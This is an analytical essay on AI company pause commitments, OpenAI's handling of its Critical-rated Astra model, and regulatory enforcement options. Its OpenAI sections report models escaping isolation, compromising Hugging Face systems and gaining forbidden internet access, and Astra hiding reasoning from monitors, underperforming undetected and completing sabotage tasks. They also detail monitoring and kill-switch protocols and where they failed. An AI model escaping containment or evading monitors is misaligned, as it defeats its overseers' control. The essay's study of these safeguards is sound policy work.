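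In its 2023 proposal, METR assumed that a company forced to continue by reckless rivals could point to an immediate danger and demand government action. Karnofsky came to think that no single threshold could serve this purpose, because one low enough to prevent serious risk would be reached long before there was evidence to persuade a government. He thought a company that paused at that point would look alarmist and make later warnings less credible.

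But uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. From 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to justify continuing by making a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from dangerous thresholds. Ambiguous evidence may not persuade a government, but in May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary.

The difference is mostly in how much a mistake would hurt the developer. Anthropic could manage the burden of ASL-3 safeguards even if they turned out to be unnecessary, but it might lose its place among the leading developers if it mistakenly paused for several years. So it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before a long halt than before a brief restriction. Karnofsky's examples show that a long halt is a poor response to weak evidence, but they don't rule out a less disruptive response.

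Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in remarks to *Time* that Mowshowitz quotes. Under the old policy, a single finding could have acted as a tripwire. Painter warned that without tripwires, danger might build up slowly and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's regular reports could show risk rising gradually, but readers would have to notice the rise and decide for themselves when it had gone too far.

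### Pausing alone

In version 3, Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its main reason for the change. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If the careful ones stop, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky added that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated that a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to others, and called for a coordinated one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

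However, the old policy already had an exception for careless rivals. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could use it only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic may pass the threshold first. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, has not yet arisen.

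Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the exception. He feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute reversal to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and that it wouldn't cause any useful public alarm. Williams and Freund reached a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, or keep it and use the exception, which would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they preferred. They did not list a commitment smaller than a pause, such as a delay of fixed length, which would be less demanding than the old promise but require more than publishing a report.

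Williams and Freund also see the loss of a possible warning as a real drawback. A company that gave up revenue to pause would show that it took the danger seriously, which might prompt governments to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable while justifying release would have less effect. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but this does not establish that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

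In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public and gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

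The word "quietly" does not fairly describe the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, because a leading company cannot blame the pace entirely on those behind it. But the statement does not call for Anthropic to restore its pause commitment. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that has long warned about AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for campaigning to speed AI up. The two probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

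In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that leading the field also accelerates it, but argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because recruits and customers reward such practices. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, so spreading them is a poor reason to accept faster progress.

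If the problem is collective action, Anthropic has good reason to seek laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that its efforts to do so fell short. Since then, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has proposed giving government the power to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. In November, Amodei called for legislation that would include independent testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

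### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Even an unwise commitment can be a promise. In 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the company's conditions for pausing were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reports both accounts and argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression these statements created.

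Hubinger later explained that he had meant the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company had made it seem more binding than it was. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that some early statements, including his own, showed poor judgment and deserved criticism.

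Few critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka called the policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but insisted that the company should be held accountable for breaking its promise. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. He believed that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people concerned about safety and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to strict ones.

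Karnofsky argues that a company can commit to the wrong thing and then have to make a burdensome pause that no one thinks is wise anymore, a problem related to what nuclear strategists call a "commitment trap". A smaller promise, such as one of limited release, reduces that danger because it is less burdensome to keep. But it does not solve the problem of trust, since Anthropic's board could revise it as easily as a promise to pause.

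### What replaced the pause

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations differ most for the most capable models. If a model could replace rare experts in designing a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to such a weapon. It recommends that the industry have a strong argument that even well-resourced groups could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require security close to RAND's Level 4.

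Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets can produce results, though Anthropic chose both the target and the test.

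Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally. The company has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether development and deployment may continue. If their case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that rivals are already creating, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

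Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review. Reviewers publish their findings but cannot block a model, and they may finish after the board has decided.

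The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Appendix A sets out three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
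| It has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

### A model whose danger nobody can rule out

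Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that might help a well-funded team design a new pathogen. Quick tests suggest it could, but a laboratory trial would take nine months. Two rivals are about to release similar models, one with weak filters.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If it could not, it would have needed stronger safeguards, and without those it would have faced a pause. It might have avoided the pause by citing the rival with weak filters, but it would then have had to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation.

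Under version 3.4, Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 protections to cover the new threat. It would publish a risk analysis on release if the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the model, but would need the agreement of the board and the trust if the risks from rivals were central to the case for approval. The promises to delay would not apply, because they cover models that automate AI research, not those that help with weapons. Anthropic could release the model to everyone, to vetted users or to nobody, and outsiders could not tell from the policy which it would choose.

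Suppose that the model might be able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and that the company concludes the model is highly capable. Anthropic does not have a clear lead, because two rivals are close behind. One of them is poorly protected, so Anthropic also cannot say that all its competitors have strong safety measures. Neither promise to delay applies, which leaves Anthropic with no commitment to delay in a close race with a careless competitor. That follows from Karnofsky's view that pausing alone achieves little, but it is also the situation that worries his critics most.

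Version 3.4 therefore mainly replaces triggers with judgment. A more dangerous model can require an extra report, board approval or an outside review, but these steps increase scrutiny without restricting the model. The remaining part of the old trigger is still all-or-nothing, with conditions attached. Anthropic suggests that it might add earlier thresholds for AI research with less demanding safeguards, but these would add levels of protection rather than an intermediate response when protection fails.

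A graduated trigger could require Anthropic to limit the pathogen model to vetted researchers until the trial ended, or for a fixed number of months. The company would not need proof of danger, and it could keep training other models while it waited. The limit would not affect the rivals' models or protect the weights from theft. Limiting outside access to the model that could replace research staff would not address the main danger, which comes from use inside the company.

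### Pauses without a trigger

Anthropic has since stopped some of its work without a rule requiring it to. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before starting.

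The announcement met some suspicion. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later training stages in the meantime. If so, the delay would be a small sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the share price rose about 7% when the market opened.

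These delays count against the idea that competition makes any unilateral slowdown impossible. They are weaker evidence about the old commitment, which might have required a pause of years. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt itself, and six weeks may not be enough to meet that condition. Anthropic decided when to start the November delay and will decide in January whether to extend it.

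Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to a graduated trigger. He suggests that after building a significantly more powerful model, a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. This would restrict one especially risky use for a set time and allow other uses. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Much will depend on who decides that a model is significantly more powerful, and on what happens if its safety is still in doubt after two weeks of testing.

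## How OpenAI responded when a model reached its highest threshold

No rule required Anthropic's pauses in 2026, but OpenAI had a rule to follow when its Astra model reached Critical for cybersecurity. It had committed in its Preparedness Framework to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, it stopped some work on Astra, delayed some and let the rest continue. It released the model 27 days after first reporting that it might be Critical.

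Two security incidents also influenced OpenAI's response. In July 2026, models it was testing got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have.

### Whether an earlier model was already Critical

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that critics were asking before August whether OpenAI had crossed its top threshold without acknowledging it. The July incident involved two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute. One route to Critical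 requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the July incident were serious enough.

Johnson's doubt applies only to that route. The other route requires a model to carry out a novel attack when given only a broad goal. It sets no severity level, though people can still disagree about which attacks are novel.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model met the standard. On 7 August, it said it had assessed previous models, including Sol, at High, but it did not name the unreleased model.

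### From 7 August to the release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Like Anthropic in May 2025, it acted before it had proof that the threshold had been crossed.

OpenAI introduced stricter security for Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and allowed the rest to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, though the framework itself uses the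 word "halt".

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that, right after the July incident, it had blocked its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of executing code, then reviewed the paused computing jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At the time of the disclosure, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. A significant number of Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

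This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Research in other areas and work on customer products continued. But Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, told *Time* that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted in Forkast).

It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the July incident and the evidence about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Two weeks later, it said the reinforcement learning pause had followed the incident and served to strengthen its training systems. Pausing workloads below the new security standard and widening monitoring are the steps most clearly tied to the threshold, because they apply to Astra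 by name.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the material in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better than Sol on this test. In work led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

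In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers outside the model added further protection, and accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk would have more requests refused. OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September without its most advanced cybersecurity functions. A small group of testers received those functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them later to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

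This last step resembles the fallback that the invented company Alder lacked. OpenAI limited the most dangerous use to a few people, so it did not have to withhold the whole model. But it set the terms after the model had crossed the threshold, and did not specify a date or test result that would widen access.

### Rules that tighten with capability

OpenAI's August monitoring rules are more precise than anything in the Preparedness Framework on partial responses. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most capable models and on their reinforcement learning, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, coverage depends on what the model can do.

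| Model | Work that OpenAI must monitor |
|---|---|
| At least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools |
| Astra, from 7 August | All of the above, plus every other use of the model with tools |

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

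For example, if a monitor flags at noon that a model in training may be trying to get round its network restrictions, staff should be told by 12:30. If they are still unsure at 1:00, they should pause the run, even if the model later turns out to have done nothing wrong. Because uncertainty is enough reason to pause, staff don't have to prove to colleagues who want the run to finish that the model is dangerous.

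The trigger is all-or-nothing for that one run, but it produces an intermediate response for the company as a whole because other training can continue. A false alarm interrupts only one run, so OpenAI can set a much lower threshold for pausing than it could if every alarm stopped all its training.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning. If the models in a training run used 1,000 hours of processor time to generate their answers, monitoring would add roughly 200 hours. The percentage is relative to the monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing power.

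### OpenAI's actions and the Critical clause

The table below shows how far OpenAI went towards the halt to development that its Critical clause requires.

| Activity | What OpenAI did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Paused for two weeks after the July incident | Temporarily |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held until 28 August | Temporarily |
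| Other training and testing of Astra | Allowed where it met the new security controls | In part |
| Smaller runs to study behaviour and safeguards | Continued under stricter controls | No |
| General release of Astra | Delayed until 3 September | Temporarily |
| Advanced cybersecurity functions | Restricted to selected testers at first | For most users |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but it could defend its conduct as consistent with the clause in at least three ways. It could argue that the clause took effect only with the formal designation on 1 September, when the safeguards were ready. It could argue that it specified the necessary controls on 7 August, the day it announced the risk, so any required halt ended at once. Or it could read "further development" as larger-scale training, which it stopped for a time.

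Each defence weakens the clause. Under the first, a company can avoid the halt by delaying the designation until it has finished its preparations. The framework partly guards against this by also requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but a forecast does not trigger the halt. The second defence leaves the halt with no effect. The third is closest to what OpenAI did, although the framework doesn't define development that way. OpenAI avoided the question in its September announcement, which described Critical as requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release but did not mention a halt.

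OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before it restarted the largest run, which was a better order than it followed for smaller ones. It let other workloads resume individually as they met the controls, and on 18 August it was still implementing security requirements it had defined over the preceding weeks. It is difficult to check whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, because OpenAI's framework still detailed security controls only for High. Much of the framework dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

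The framework requires staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, a level of performance that counts as good enough. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% without saying what rate it had required. Readers could see that Astra improved on Sol but couldn't tell whether it had met the threshold.

OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were adequate. It invited government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model, and outsiders helped search for jailbreaks. However, the framework does not require any outsider to agree before the company continues.

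An independent judgment would have been especially useful on monitoring. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being caught.

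OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules in its other evaluations. In one of those evaluations, the hardest tasks gave the model an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This large difference is encouraging, but a model that can hide its abilities on request makes all test results somewhat less reliable, including the ones that reassured OpenAI. If testers discover that a Critical model has any ability to undermine its safeguards, the framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI concluded that the case for Astra's safeguards met this requirement, and released the model while continuing to investigate.

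The Astra case is the clearest example so far of possible substitution, the use of an intermediate response where a halt would otherwise have been ordered. On a broad reading of the clause, OpenAI replaced a halt to development with partial pauses. The reading most favourable to the company is that the clause required no halt after 7 August, and the partial pauses went further than the clause required. The clause is not drafted clearly enough to settle which reading is correct.

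### Weighing OpenAI's own account

OpenAI presented the episode as evidence that it was willing to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that Astra's result showed new models could do unprecedented things in the real world. He said companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an article from December, also reports the company's view that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage.

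Outside reactions were cooler. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, and that OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, though it also paused some training that year. Forlini found it hard to judge whether the new protocols were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident.

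The cost is also hard to measure. Experts consulted by *Fortune* estimated that the computing used to investigate the July incident cost between $4 million and $15 million, but this leaves out delayed research and lost sales. Since OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before August, outsiders cannot calculate how late the model was.

Almost everything known about the case comes from OpenAI, which had to follow the rule and benefited from continuing. Its account is still good evidence on some matters, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a decline in monitorability or a delay to its largest run. The account makes it credible that a leading developer can sort its work by risk, stop part of it within days and restart the rest under tighter controls. That undermines the assumption that a company must either continue everything or stop everything.

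It is unclear whether the partial pauses were enough. Astra might have been safe without them, or it might have caused harm that OpenAI did not detect. No comparable company halted all development of a similar model, so the result can't be compared with that of a full halt. The pauses were also short, and a company that accepts a delay of a few weeks may refuse one that lasts a year.

OpenAI's reading of its own rules is another reason for caution. In February 2026, critics accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate by themselves for long periods. The framework gives both sides some support, since it lists the safeguard without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy in the adjacent description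 of the risk. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading, and no outside body could overrule it.

### The September pause and the procedures that followed

OpenAI stopped more of its research in September than it had when Astra crossed the threshold. After the incident on 20 September, it ended the affected training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company planned to resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further security tests. The pause ended on 1 October.

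*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, said that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI planned to begin a new training run with additional alignment training rather than restart the affected one, and it warned that it might pause again. The response was therefore still intermediate for the company as a whole, but for its most capable models it was close to a halt in training.

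The incident was also an early test of the August rules. The Chinese journalist 吴 (2026) reported in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff began their review three minutes later, but that they ended the run only after two and a half hours. Detection was well inside its target, but if this was an alert of the highest priority, the teams should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed, which may account for much of the delay.

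OpenAI has since built that equipment. Its *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system connected to every research workload that runs a model. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, not counting the time staff take to reach that decision. Model output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a technical failure does not leave models running without control.

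OpenAI attributed the September pause to a failed assumption in its safety case. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring worked as expected, but the assumption about internet access proved false. When a safety case is used this way, each assumption serves as a trigger, because the company should stop and reconsider if it proves false. A capability threshold would have missed this problem, since the protection around the model could fail without the model becoming more capable.

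On 28 September, OpenAI set out early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI models behave in new ways at each level of capability. The documentation requirement applies to every frontier run, even when no model has crossed a threshold. A document can meet this requirement without being convincing, and OpenAI still judges for itself whether the document is convincing.

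In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI organised its procedures around three stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that during research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the isolated environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. The automatic pause removes the judgment that the August rules left to staff, at least for this easily recognised event.

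Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. Employees may then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before releasing it to the public, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before internal use and another before public release. A model that fails the second review can remain in internal use, which gives OpenAI an option between releasing it and halting development. The company reported that it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

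The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents left their test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. If the figure is right, the two incidents that led to pauses were a small part of the total, and much less is publicly known about how OpenAI responded to the others.

In November, OpenAI also rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, so the rating that had disrupted its research in August now applied to its current products. Because Critical is the highest threshold in the Preparedness Framework, a model with much stronger cyberattack capabilities than Astra would not cross another one. Any new restriction would have to come from the stage reviews, a safety case or a decision by the company's leaders.

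## What regulators can do short of stopping a model

A government can restrict a model even when the developer's framework has no higher threshold left, as is now the case for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. The law determines whether officials can do anything milder than ban the model. Several laws and bills would let them demand information, order repairs or limit access. The theory of how to choose among these measures comes from older fields, including mine safety and nursing home inspection.

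### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only when a company does not respond. They drew these measures as a pyramid, with persuasion as the wide base because most cases should end there. If the company keeps resisting, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

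On this account, persuasion works because the regulator can impose severe sanctions if it fails. A company takes a warning letter more seriously if the sender could close it down. But a regulator whose only sanction is closure will hardly ever use it, and companies know this. Suppose an AI company would gain $50 million by releasing a model with weak filters, and a ban would cost it $2 billion. If the company puts the chance of a ban at 1 in 100, its expected loss is $20 million and it will go ahead. A $100 million fine with a 3 in 4 chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $75 million, which is more than the company would gain, so the fine would deter it even though a ban would cost far more.

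The main objection to escalating penalties is that regulators may never move past warnings. They may depend on the company for technical knowledge, fear losing in court, or hesitate to damage an industry that their government wants to promote. Once companies notice that warnings only lead to more warnings, they stop expecting harsher penalties, and persuasion becomes less effective too. Because regulators can grow too close to the companies they oversee, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the same right to take a company to court.

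Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that when a risk is catastrophic, a regulator may not have time to escalate gradually and may need to start with severe measures. A warning letter is little use against a company about to take an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them and the state punishes violations. Frontier AI law has moved in roughly this direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The laws differ in how much the state can do once a company has published its framework.

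### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more steps for dealing with frontier developers than any American law in force. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

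If the Commission suspects a problem, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which is close to the persuasion at the base of the pyramid. It can request documents and, if these do not settle the matter, evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending an alert. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers adequate commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses a required measure up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

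The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order, which partly answers Baldwin and Black, and it doesn't have to take any of them. Under the Act, it can order mitigation only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, but no evaluation result automatically leads to a restriction.

Developers have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, five days before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025. The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall apply to the market, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches it. The Commission could therefore keep a model from European customers, but it has no clear power to order a developer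 to pause training.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, applies earlier in development. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI signed the code, and its GPT-6.2 models are already at Critical for cybersecurity, so on a plain reading it needs to define a level above Critical. OpenAI expects to update its companion framework as legal requirements develop.

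Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get round safeguards. For example, if the invented company Alder decides that a model completing more than 50% of a set of attack tasks is too dangerous, it might subtract 15 percentage points for ability its testers may have missed and treat 35% as the limit. A model that scores 40% would then fail, although its score is below the level that Alder considers dangerous.

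Under the code, a developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Unlike most company frameworks, the code sets out an intermediate response in advance, which is to restrict availability, for instance through narrower terms of use. But the developer chooses among the options, and the code does not specify how long a restriction should last. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

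### California, New York and other states

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, and neither gives officials the power to stop a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes an Illinois law that also centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before releasing it, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1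 million per violation.

In California, a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. It could be fined for ignoring a clear promise to halt, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. But this also gives companies a reason to write promises that are easy to keep. Ayres and Braithwaite envisioned a regulator that would reject rules that were too easy, but California doesn't approve frameworks before they take effect.

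California's penalty is also small for the largest developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, while a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly offset the gain from releasing a major model a week early, though a public finding that the company broke its commitments might harm it more.

New York's legislature initially passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced this ban with duties much like California's. When the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

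Even a duty to report may begin too late to give warning. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws define some critical safety incidents by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In California, the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without any reported injury, so the incident might not have met either definition. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk.

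States have since looked for stronger measures. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The monitors might help the state learn of a problem earlier. But adding emergency shutdowns to the current law would leave a large gap between a $1 million fine and a full stop.

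### China

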